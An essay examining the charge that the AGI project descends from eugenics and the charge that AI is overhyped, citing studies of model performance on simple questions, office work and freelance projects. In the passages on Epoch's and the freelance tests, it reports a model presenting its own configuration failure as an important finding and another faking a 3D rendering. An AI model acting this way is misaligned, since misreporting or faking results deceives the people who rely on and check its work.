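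The examples from insurance and lending are serious, but most involve narrow programs that estimate a risk or a cost, and a company could keep selling these even if it abandoned AGI. "Metaeugenics" also covers so much that it is hard to say what it excludes. If it includes both a student's embarrassment about an essay and Carrie Buck's sterilisation, we can't use the term to judge how bad something is. Williams would probably accept that the problem is wider than AI, since they call it "really our eugenics problem", but then the fault isn't distinctive to the people who want to build AGI.

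### Performance and worth

One reply to these critics is that a measure can be useful whatever its inventors wanted. Galton also pioneered correlation, which researchers now use to detect racial discrimination. IQ tests helped researchers show that lead from petrol and paint was harming children. Virginia relied partly on a test of this kind to sterilise Carrie Buck, but similar tests have since spared people from execution. In 2002 the US Supreme Court banned the execution of people with intellectual disabilities, and American courts now consider IQ scores when they decide whom the ban protects.

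Another reply is that ranking performance doesn't imply a ranking of worth. A swimming coach can rank a squad by speed without implying that the slowest swimmer matters least. Similarly, researchers who find that one model reasons better than another, or better than most people, are making no claim about anyone's rights. This is a good answer to the claim that any scale of intelligence is eugenic in itself, and it applies to the work of Legg and Hutter and of Hendrycks and his co-authors, who measure machines.

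The reply that a test only measures performance fails when someone uses the score to withhold what people are owed regardless of ability. A driving examiner may refuse a bad driver a licence, because the licence is meant to show that someone can drive safely. But people do not have to be good at defining words or counting coins to deserve children or medical treatment. Virginia's officials could not have defended themselves by saying that the Stanford-Binet test only measured performance, because they treated a low score as a reason to value someone less.

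It also fails when people make intelligence the source of everything valuable. If all that civilisation has to offer came from intelligence, it would be hard to explain what people with very little of it contribute, or why a machine with more of it shouldn't matter more than we do. Hawking and his co-authors, who were warning about AI, surely didn't mean this. But someone who says that a superintelligent machine ought to rule because it is cleverer than we are is repeating Aristotle's argument for slavery, with people as the slaves.

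## The case against the eugenics charge

Nobody seriously disputes that Julian Huxley was a eugenicist who popularized the word "transhumanism." Defenders of the seven movements question what we can infer from this about the people building AGI, or trying to stop it, seventy years later.

The best-known defence is an essay in the magazine *Asterisk* by Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer with many friends among effective altruists. Brennan attacks the acronym TESCREAL, which Gebru and Torres need to connect Huxley's transhumanists to the other groups it covers. The essay doesn't discuss eugenics, so it can't answer the charge by itself.

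### Opposite aims under one label

Brennan's main example is the disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen, both of whom Gebru and Torres place in the bundle. Yudkowsky, who fears that AGI would kill everyone, wants AI research to stop indefinitely. Andreessen wants it to speed up, and thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths among the sick and starving.

The quarrel became nastier in April 2026, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home. Andreessen blamed the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult", while Yudkowsky condemned the attack and partly blamed people who want unregulated AI, according to RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026). Brennan told RNS that the two sides expect different technologies. Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did. Many safety advocates think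 it could either kill everyone or take apart the asteroid belt to build a shell of solar collectors around the sun, where immortal people would live.

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh went further in 2023. *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* calls the TESCREAL idea a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. They criticized the acronym again in *Are we living in fast times?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Bungacast.

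The label "conspiracy theory" is unfair, because Gebru and Torres rely on published writings, known donations and shared offices, and their argument doesn't require anyone to have plotted in secret. The complaint about incompatible tenets is stronger. The Extropians trusted free markets more than governments, while Hughes is a social democrat who found the transhumanists of the 1990s exciting but not interested enough in social justice. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong made a similar complaint about the people Gebru and Torres had grouped him with: "I've never in my life met a cosmist; apparently I'm great friends with them."

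Before interviewing Torres, RU Sirius, a longtime associate of transhumanism, wondered whether many people "buy into the whole philosophical bundle". The answer depends on the definition of a TESCREAList, and Torres's June 2023 article for Truthdig gives two. Links to more than one movement are enough to meet the loose definition, while the stricter one requires endorsing most or all of the seven ideologies. Only the stricter definition describes a believer, so showing that half of Silicon Valley meets the loose one would not show that half of Silicon Valley wants to colonise the galaxy.

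Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, scholars of AI ethics who share many of Gebru's concerns, have a related worry about ideas of AGI rather than the movements. In their study of definitions of AGI, they name Gebru and Torres among the sceptics who risk treating their target as "more homogenous and congruent than it actually is". An engineer who wants a machine that can do office work and a cosmist who wants a successor to humanity may both say "AGI", but a history of the cosmist's hopes doesn't cover the engineer's.

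Brennan concedes that the acronym refers to something real. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree on very little, both think citizens should elect their leaders and have a right to criticise them. Yudkowsky and Andreessen likewise share assumptions that most people would find strange: that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very odd, that AI will do much to decide how it goes, and that intelligences descended from us should spread across the stars. Brennan thinks the label can help a confused outsider follow the conversation, but that it is a mistake to assume everyone in the conversation believes all of its premises. An effective altruist, for example, may accept the arguments about dangerous AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman.

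Torres replies that these are family disputes, which can be vicious even though the family agrees about nearly everything else. Torres told RNS that effective altruists and accelerationists differ about timing, since many effective altruists think society isn't ready for superintelligence and accelerationists think it is. Both still want a civilisation that spans many galaxies. Brennan partly agrees, and compares the rationalists' dislike of Andreessen to the way Lutherans most hate "a different kind of Lutheran".

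Torres also accepts that not every TESCREAList holds the most radical views, but says the most influential ones often do. This is a fair reply to the charge of treating the movement as monolithic, at least when the argument is about its leaders.

The family comparison defends Gebru and Torres's claim that the movements share an origin and many members, because relatives can quarrel and still be related. It is a weaker defence of their claim that the shared beliefs drive the race to build AGI. If the same vision of a future among the stars leads Andreessen to promote AI and Yudkowsky to campaign for a ban, that vision may help explain why they argue about AI, but it can't by itself explain why anyone builds AGI. To explain the race, Gebru and Torres need something that the builders have and Yudkowsky lacks, such as optimism about the technology or a company to run.

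The disagreement also weakens the claim that the old prejudices persist throughout the movements, since Bostrom's 1996 email is very weak evidence about the views of someone who joined effective altruism twenty years later to buy mosquito nets.

### Other ancestors

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University who works on machine intelligence, told RNS that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and leaves out parts of AI's past that don't fit it. One omission is the origin of Herbert Simon's prediction about thinking machines, which he made in 1957, the year Huxley published "Transhumanism". Simon's ambition grew out of his own work on computer programs that proved theorems and didn't depend on Huxley's essay.

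Transhumanism also has roots outside eugenics. In the 1790s, about ninety years before Galton coined the word "eugenics", the French philosopher Condorcet predicted that human abilities would improve without any fixed limit and that lifespans would lengthen indefinitely. He also opposed slavery and argued that women should have the vote, so in his case the hope of surpassing human limits went with a belief in equality.

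Hughes belongs to this tradition. He calls his position "technoprogressive" and describes it as part of 250 years of Enlightenment thought. In 2014 he and about a dozen other futurists met in Paris and wrote a declaration urging transhumanists to ally with campaigns for reproductive rights and disability rights. Hughes (2021) recalls in *EcoSocialism and the Technoprogressive Perspective* that more than a hundred people and organisations eventually endorsed it. He also draws on ecosocialists, who reject population control because it usually focuses on how many children the poor have, the same worry that Galton's programme began with.

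Hughes quotes Leon Trotsky, who wrote in 1924 that people would cut down mountains and rebuild the earth to their own taste. In the same book, Trotsky expected people to remake themselves until the average person reached the level of Aristotle or Goethe. He wanted everyone to improve and expected a socialist society to bring this about.

Some early transhumanist thinkers who supported eugenics also opposed its worst features. In 1939 Huxley and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who had written in the 1920s about growing babies outside the womb, signed a statement by a group of mostly British and American geneticists. It condemned the doctrine that good genes belong to particular peoples, and said that nobody could fairly compare individuals' inborn qualities until society gave them roughly equal opportunities, which Virginia's officials had never given Carrie Buck.

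Eugenics also had supporters in nearly every political camp, so a link to a eugenicist does little to distinguish one modern movement from another. Margaret Sanger, whose campaign did a great deal to give American women access to contraception, was a eugenicist. Most people who object to transhumanism because of Huxley would not object to contraception because of Sanger.

Gebru and Torres have a good answer to the examples of people who opposed coercion, because their charge doesn't depend on coercion. They object to the wish to produce superior people, especially more intelligent ones, and they count voluntary genetic choice as eugenics too. Someone can reject racism and compulsory sterilisation and still rank people by intelligence. The 1939 statement helps their case because it named intelligence, alongside health and fellow feeling, among the inherited traits that society should try to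 increase.

Those who make the charge can also answer the comparison with contraception. Women want contraception for reasons unrelated to improving the species, and they wanted it long before Sanger. But transhumanism shares some of its content with eugenics, since both aim to improve human beings.

Torres's reply to Lazar is weaker. Torres told RNS that the acronym is fairly new and increasingly used. Torres added that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", and that critics have good reason to be upset about a movement so dangerous, powerful and often racist. But neither the popularity of a history nor the anger in it shows whether its omissions matter.

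*TESCREAL*, a later encyclopedia entry by Torres, gives a broader account. It dates the movement to the early 1990s and traces its roots to nineteenth-century Russian cosmism as well as twentieth-century eugenics. Nikolai Fedorov, the founder of Russian cosmism, wanted science to bring back to life everyone who had ever died. His project was very different from selective breeding, since it would include all the paupers and criminals whom Galton wanted to stop having children.

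This changes the first step of the original argument, that eugenicists developed transhumanism. They certainly developed some of it, but even Torres traces the hopes its followers talk about most, such as living forever and settling space, to a separate source.

### When origins count

Even if Gebru and Torres are right about every ancestor of the AGI project, it would be a mistake to infer that the project is bad just because its ancestors were. Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy, which means judging something by its origins instead of by what it is now. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are an unreliable guide to chemistry, but he was right that benzene has a ring structure.

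Statistics is a harder test, because its founders were eugenicists and developed it partly for eugenic purposes. In 1886 Galton published a study of the heights of 928 adults and their parents. He found that the children of unusually tall parents were tall, but less so than their parents:

expected height of child above average = 2/3 × height of parents above average

If parents are on average 3 inches taller than is typical for their sex, their children will typically be about 2 inches taller than is typical for theirs. Galton called this effect regression, and he cared about it because he wanted to know whether the children of gifted parents would be as gifted as their parents.

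The same thing happens whenever two measurements are imperfectly related. If both vary equally widely, the fraction is the correlation between them. Suppose a clinic picks patients whose blood pressure is 30 points above average, and the correlation between one reading and the next is 0.6. Their second reading will be about 0.6 × 30 = 18 points above average, even without treatment. A drug company that tested a useless pill on these patients could credit it with the 12-point fall. Researchers avoid this mistake by giving some patients a dummy pill and comparing the groups.

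Galton's follower Karl Pearson developed the modern formula for correlation and became the first Galton Professor of Eugenics in London. In 1925 he and Margaret Moul used statistics to argue against Jewish immigration to Britain. But a doctor who calculates the expected fall in blood pressure is not continuing Pearson's campaign, because the calculation and its answer would be the same if Galton had limited his research to sweet peas.

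Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, thinks this kind of history makes ancestry a poor basis for accusations. In *Beginning the intelligence age* (The Immanent Frame, 2026), she argues that early twentieth-century eugenics was a normal application of science rather than a perversion of it. Connections to eugenics are therefore too widespread to be discrediting on their own. If a link to Galton were enough to condemn AI, it would also condemn most medical trials, including those that show which treatments don't work.

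Critics of AGI draw a different lesson from the statistics example. DAIR, Gebru's institute, points readers of its page on the TESCREAL paper to an article by the mathematician Aubrey Clayton on how eugenics shaped statistics. Clayton argues that the field's founders wanted their conclusions about race and class to look objective, and that this affected the methods they left behind. He means significance tests in particular, which measure how easily chance alone could produce a result. Researchers often treat a "significant" difference as an important one, although even a trivial difference will pass the test in a large enough sample.

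Clayton uses the history to look for a fault in what statisticians do now, so his argument is not a fallacy. If they had stopped misusing significance tests, the founders' motives would interest only historians.

Origins therefore do count when the original aim still explains present conduct. A good test is whether people would act differently if the aim had never existed. Alabama's 1901 constitution took the vote from anyone convicted of a crime "involving moral turpitude". Its drafters had openly set out to establish white supremacy, and they chose the crimes they thought Black people were more likely to commit. In 1985 the US Supreme Court unanimously struck the rule down in *Hunter v. Underwood*, a case brought by men who had lost the vote for passing bad cheques. The Court held that the drafters had meant to discriminate and that the rule still had that effect. The drafters' deaths were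 no defence, because their aim explained why those crimes were on the list.

Some parts of the AGI project do better on this test than others. A company that only wanted to sell machines to replace office workers might write OpenAI's economic definition of AGI without having heard of Huxley. The PELTIV score, which gave effective altruists points only for an IQ above 120, is harder to explain without the old belief that an IQ score shows how much a person can contribute. The people who tested the score shared that belief with Goddard and Terman, but not their aim of controlling who had children.

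Torres isn't simply committing the genetic fallacy, because the argument includes a claim about what moves people now. According to Torres, the TESCREAL framework looks for the "root causes" of the AGI race, and people who understand these will be better able to deal with its harms. The origins count if that causal claim is true, but evidence about Huxley can't support the moral conclusion without it. The genetic fallacy objection therefore applies to the last step of the argument, from descent to blame, which depends heavily on the causal claim.

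Van Geuns suggests a connection between eugenics and AI that doesn't depend on one having descended from the other. In 1904 Galton wrote that eugenics should become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". He hoped science would replace religion as the authority on how to live and move humanity faster in the direction it was already going. The Immanent Frame article finds the same promise in the manifestos of Altman, Andreessen and Dario Amodei, who wrote that AI would get us there "more quickly". The resemblance is real and worth noting even if none of the three ever read Galton. But it lies in a faith in progress, which socialists and liberals have shared and which needn't involve ranking people.

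Some defenders have tried to turn the argument from origins against the critics. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, traces Gebru and Torres's own rhetoric to theological and political debates of the early and middle twentieth century about determinism and the Christian hope of a thousand years of peace. This history could be accurate without weakening the critics' argument, but it shows how easily someone can find awkward origins for almost any set of ideas.

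Brennan's attack on Torres's politics has a similar limitation, because someone could reject everything Torres has written about technology and still agree that the wish for AGI grew out of eugenics. Torres has called for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies and to disabled people who need ventilators. The question is pointed because disabled people were among the main victims of eugenics.

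### Fear without transhumanism

Gebru and Torres present the hope of paradise and the fear of extinction as two sides of one belief. Many people who fear AGI could answer that they have no particular view about how to improve human beings. They think that someone may soon build a machine more capable than we are, that nobody knows how to control it, and that it might kill us. These predictions about machines may be wrong, but people can check them without deciding whether human lifespans should be extended.

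Brennan argues that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts, such as whether AI might drive us extinct within thirty years. People who think it might will worry about AI more than climate change. The longtermist philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change causes human extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan observes that a longtermist who took only this risk seriously would have to consider temporarily banning aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for that because they think other dangers are much greater.

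The numbers support Brennan here. About eight billion people are alive, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing them all in the near future amounts to an expected eight million deaths:

0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic treats 10% as the minimum risk, which works out to 800 million expected deaths among the roughly 8 billion people alive today. Like the previous calculation, this one leaves out anyone not yet born, so we can conclude that the risk deserves attention without counting Bostrom's 10^58 simulated people. The argument depends entirely on the forecast, and the best reply is to show that the forecast is wrong.

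Brennan also denies that many people base their lives on tiny probabilities multiplied by enormous populations. Most people who worry about AI expect it to arrive well before 2100. Philosophers in the movement generally treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to be solved. Effective altruists call refusing to follow such reasoning all the way "getting off the crazy train", although Brennan admits that they struggle to give a principle for where they stop. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of the movement, has supported work for people alive now as well as for future generations.

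Torres, a former transhumanist who now criticizes the movement, supports a moratorium on AI research and told RNS that trying to achieve the techno-utopian vision would end in human extinction. So people can have reason to fear AGI without being transhumanists.

The critics' best answer is that the forecast doesn't explain everything said by people alarmed about AGI. Truthdig reports that when asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky replied that enough people should survive to feed themselves and keep the species going, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday".

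Brennan defends Yudkowsky's willingness to risk nuclear war over AI on the grounds that governments have run such risks since 1945 and that a ban on AI research would need some threat of force behind it. This is a good defence of deterrence but a poor one of Yudkowsky's answer about survivors. Suppose AGI would certainly kill all eight billion of us, and a war to prevent it would leave a million people alive. If we count only people now living, the war saves one in 8,000. Nearly all the rest of the case for the war has to come from the value of future generations, and Yudkowsky himself mentioned reaching the stars.

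The critics can therefore show that longtermist values affect how much some people would sacrifice to stop AGI. They have not shown that the fear itself depends on those values, let alone on a wish for superior people. Even Yudkowsky, in his answer, does not favor clever survivors over others.

This objection weakens the third step of the original argument, that hope and fear of AGI belong to a single faith. It also clears many of AGI's opponents of the charge. It is a much weaker defense of the people building AGI. A forecast of disaster gives them a reason to be careful or to stop, so they must have some other reason for wanting to build it.

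## Whether the performance of AI systems answers the charge of hype

The hype charge contains several claims, and one result can refute one of them without touching the others:

- *Language models can't reason.* A solution to a hard problem that nobody had solved would refute this, and 2026 produced several, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They don't refute the claim that the models lack understanding in some sense that no test can detect.
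- *"AGI" has no agreed meaning.* No theorem could refute this. People would have to settle on a definition, and they haven't.
- *AGI isn't close.* Evidence about this has to cover a wide range of mental work, and to show whether the machines do it dependably.
- *The benefits are oversold.* Only benefits could refute this, such as higher output per worker or diseases cured.

The mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026 therefore settle the question about reasoning, but they are limited evidence on the last two claims, which several groups have tested more directly.

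### Easy questions, asked again and again

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google looked for easy things that AI models get wrong, whereas most AI tests look for the hardest thing a model can do. They wrote questions that need no expertise, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Four people tried each original question with only pen and paper, and the researchers kept it if at least three got it right. They also wrote three close variants of each original, for a total of 136 families of four questions, or 544 questions.

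Each model answered every question six times. If it was right c times out of six, the chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to pick four things from c. Six correct answers give a score of 1, but five give only 5/15, or a third. The researchers then multiplied the scores of the four questions in the family. A model that slips once in 24 answers therefore loses two thirds of its credit for that family.

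| Model | Right on a single try | Right every time, across the family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading a picture, usually by miscounting objects or misjudging a position or direction. Giving a model more time to reason helped a lot with text and symbols but much less with pictures. In another 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed what the researchers had changed, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle with a changed key condition.

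Toby Walsh's prediction that Astra would fail at things an eight-year-old can do was right, at least about a few pictures. But the exam doesn't show that people are more dependable than the best models. The researchers chose questions that at least one of several older models had answered wrong, so the selection was biased against machines. The people who tried the original questions were right only 90.8% of the time. If mistakes were independent, someone with that success rate would get 16 answers in a row right about 21% of the time (0.908^16 ≈ 0.21). Kelly and her colleagues didn't test people for consistency, so nobody knows the real figure.

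The exam gives better evidence that models and people fail at different things. People did best on pictures and worst on logic and arithmetic, while the models did the reverse. This matters to employers because they have long experience of the mistakes people make, but little experience with machines that can help with advanced mathematics and still miscount mugs.

### Doing Epoch's work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. In the October round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models each tried 11 tasks covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and experiment design. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

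Epoch's staff graded the models' work by the standards they apply to each other, and a score of 100% meant they would be happy to hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average, at 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. Every piece of work would have been rejected or sent back if a person had submitted it.

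In a trial experiment on other AI models, Astra set the limit on the length of answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A competent researcher might also set the limit too low, but would probably wonder why so many answers were blank.

Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models matched an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is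 a problem for any company that hopes to use AI to check the work of AI.

This is strong evidence against the claim that AGI has arrived, if AGI means doing most mental work as well as the people now employed to do it. The tasks are few and come from one small organisation, and a real new employee could ask questions and revise a draft. But Epoch's work is done on a computer, and much of it is programming and data analysis, which suit language models unusually well, so we expect these models to do worse in many other jobs.

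It is much weaker evidence that AGI is far away. In February, when the Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to get AI to do his job, the AI failed every task. By October, Fable 5.1 drew basic charts so well that Epoch dropped that task from the test and partly automated it. If the October and November scores are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in about a month.

### Freelance projects, jobs and productivity

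The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that clients have paid freelancers to do, including architecture, animation, audio and web design. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it. When the index came out, the best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Eight months later Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

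Part of that gain may have come from better equipment. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the newer models could use more than 30 professional programs and work on each project for up to 24 hours, while a second AI acted as a demanding client and asked for changes. The newer models still fell short on more than four in five projects. GPT-5.5 faked a rendering of a 3D design, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry.

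Long office projects were harder still. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test in which models had to work from thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. Fable 5 did best, but it met every requirement on only 3% of the 91 tasks. That score understates how much of the work it got right, because missing one requirement fails the whole task. A worker who met each of 20 independent requirements 85% of the time would complete only about 4% of tasks perfectly (0.85^20 ≈ 0.04). But each task would contain three faults on average, and a client who had to find and fix them might save little time.

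Even a perfect score on such tests wouldn't show that AI could take over a profession. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas much of a job is working out what needs doing. Critics can still fairly use low scores to show that AI isn't ready to replace freelancers.

AI's effect on employment is hard to measure. Employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, so payroll records are better evidence than announcements. In August 2025 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford estimated that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Two months later the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption in the American job market as a whole. Both findings could be right,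 since young people in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce. Both studies cover a period before the agents of 2026, so neither is a good guide to how those agents are affecting employment now.

People's reports of how much AI helps them are unreliable. In early 2025 the AI evaluation group METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools are much better now, so the 19% figure is out of date, but companies that estimate productivity gains from AI by asking staff can still make the same error.

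Hong and her colleagues think AI's economic impact is growing more slowly than its benchmark scores because work at 65% of the required standard still needs a person to find and fix every fault. They think the gains will come task by task, as AI passes 100% on each. A model can therefore be astonishing while its effect on the economy is modest. The charge of overselling is true of anyone who has promised large savings across a whole business today, but it could become false quite quickly for particular tasks.

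### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a position between the companies and their critics. "Normal" is a misleading word, because they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They think AI will transform the economy, but over decades, and as a tool that people continue to control.

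They distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion, which happen at different speeds. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, developing a better language model is invention, turning it into a research tool for lawyers is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. Diffusion depends on training, liability, professional rules and the habits of partners. A better model speeds up invention much more than it speeds up innovation or diffusion.

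Electricity is a good precedent, because electric motors worked long before they brought factories large gains. Many factory owners who bought motors around 1900 used them to turn the same shafts and belts that steam engines had turned, and gained little. Those gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories with a separate motor on each machine.

On this view, the hype is about how quickly AI will change work. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that no milestone a company might reach in the laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, whether Astra is AGI matters little to a nurse or an accountant, whose job will change when an employer reorganises it.

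Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation to study these obstacles, and criticised people who treat them as the end of the discussion. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly but clinical trials will still take years, so Kapoor and his colleagues want to know whether better methods could make the trials faster. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, so their view gives little support to the claim that the technology doesn't work.

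The newsletter AI as Normal Technology complained in 2025 that people were adopting its view out of disappointment with GPT-5. A change to one product is little evidence about decades of economic history. The same caution applies to the Riemann proof, which is a major feat of invention but has so far changed very little about how most people work.

The evidence on adoption is mixed. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology. A model that can operate ordinary office software also removes one reason for delay, since the employer doesn't need to rebuild anything first. But a lawyer may use a chatbot every day in a firm that still bills, hires and checks its work as it did in 2020. Stewart's figures show that individuals are adopting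 AI quickly, while Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is mainly about how soon organizations will change the way they work.

Programming is the best evidence against the charge of hype. Within about two years, Anthropic's engineers went from writing most of their code to mostly directing Claude. This is about the easiest case for adoption, because Anthropic makes the tool and a computer can run the code and catch many of the errors. It still shows that a profession can change within a few years if the obstacles are low enough.

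### When AI does the research

The best objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI may soon do most AI research. Steam engines didn't design better steam engines, so the history of earlier technologies may be a poor guide to one that improves itself. Narayanan acknowledges that this is a strong objection, and says his framework holds "unless and until" such a break with the past occurs.

If AI does a share s of the research instantly and the rest takes as long as before, research goes 1 / (1 − s) times as fast. A share of 26%, Anthropic's estimate for August 2026, would make research only about 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go 10 times as fast, and at 99%, 100 times. Automating the last few tasks therefore speeds up research far more than automating the first few, so the effect of automation could look modest until shortly before it became enormous.

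Choosing what to work on may be among those last tasks. In *Moving faster than policy*, a newsletter summarising Anthropic's figures for May 2026, heeki notes that Claude was still weak at picking problems in engineering and research, though improving. Kapoor and his colleagues gave AI agents open-ended research projects, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor's team thinks AI has progressed far more on tasks that a computer can check than on tasks that it can't.

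Epoch's results support Narayanan and Kapoor's view, including the experiment that Astra misread. But the reviewers judged papers written before Astra came out, and Epoch plans to repeat the test with better models because it thinks the result might change. If agents began to produce research that experts accepted, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to reconsider their view of the speed of invention. They could still argue that hospitals and courts would be slow to use what the agents invented.

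### "Pure speculation"

A firmer sceptical argument appeared on 4 November 2026, after all the year's results except the proofs of late November. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), a group of philosophers and computer scientists, call the expectation of imminent AGI "baseless" in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*. They are replying to a paper in which Alan Chan and others, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, predict that AI will do all AI research by 2028 and that superhuman AI will quickly follow.

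Their argument goes as follows:

- Nobody can give a precise plan for building AGI. If anyone knew how, they would have done it already.
- The forecasters are therefore counting on AI to work it out.
- Writing and debugging code is not enough to show that AI could. If we don't know how to build machines more intelligent than ourselves, we have no reason to expect our machines to know.
- Progress might also stop for lack of data or hardware, or for lack of some discovery about the mind that nobody has yet made.
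- Imminent AGI is therefore "pure speculation", and any rational estimate of the chance that it destroys us is tiny.

The argument about plans is weak. In 1961 NASA knew roughly how to reach the Moon and still needed eight years to do it. Engineers can also succeed without a plan. Nobody in 2019 could have described the steps from GPT-2 to a model that helps prove famous theorems.

The Riemann proof came 16 days after the article and is a direct counterexample to the general principle behind its third step. For 167 years people did not know how to prove the hypothesis, and then a machine they had built supplied much of the proof. Hattiangadi and her colleagues can reply that a computer can confirm each step of a mathematical proof, whereas no program can check whether a new design for a mind is a good one. This reply would be reasonable and fits what Kapoor and Epoch found. But it is a narrower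 claim than the one they made, and the difficulty it describes may or may not last.

Their strongest point is that unknown bottlenecks make Chan's forecast highly uncertain. But they count that uncertainty only against the forecast. Not knowing whether a missing discovery stands in the way does not justify near-certainty that one does. Ege Erdil, who expects a long wait for full automation, still gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. To justify an estimate near zero, they would need to argue that a barrier exists, and they list only possible barriers.

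Hattiangadi and her colleagues make a stronger case against the promised benefits of AGI. Some enthusiasts expect AGI to solve climate change. Hattiangadi and her colleagues say that even a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe requires cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 18% before the end of the decade. They also say that AI's share of the world's energy use is on course to reach 3% by 2030, with fossil fuels supplying most of the additional energy. Even if an AGI designed a much better reactor in 2029, people would still have to build the reactors before they could reduce emissions.

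### Predictions with dates

People who build AI have a long record of setting dates too early, as these three failed predictions show. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, then at Google, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists a decade later. Elon Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025, or within two years.

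In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Anthropic's engineers are probably among the heaviest users of AI, yet Claude's share of the company's merged code was just over 80% in May 2026, according to heeki's summary, and passed 90% only by September. Amodei's prediction also failed, but by about a year rather than by decades.

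OpenAI has had some success with its predictions and goals. Sam Altman wrote in June 2025 that 2026 would probably bring systems able to produce novel insights, and it did. That October he announced the goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. When Astra came out that September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was the intern he had wanted, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers. OpenAI both set this goal and judged that it had met it, so this success is weaker evidence than the prediction about insights, which outsiders could check.

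Sceptics have done badly when they named something that language models would never do. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Within about a year, chatbots could answer questions about this correctly. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by 2029. GPT-4 got an A on one of them within months.

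The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a mixed record as a forecaster. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, he published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He was right that false statements would remain a problem, but the title was badly wrong as a forecast of what the technology could go on to do. He also correctly predicted, contrary to Musk's forecast, that AGI would not arrive in 2025.

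His most interesting prediction is still open. In May 2022 he offered to bet Musk $100,000 that by 2029 AI would manage no more than two of these five things:

- follow a film and explain what is going on in it
- answer questions about a novel reliably
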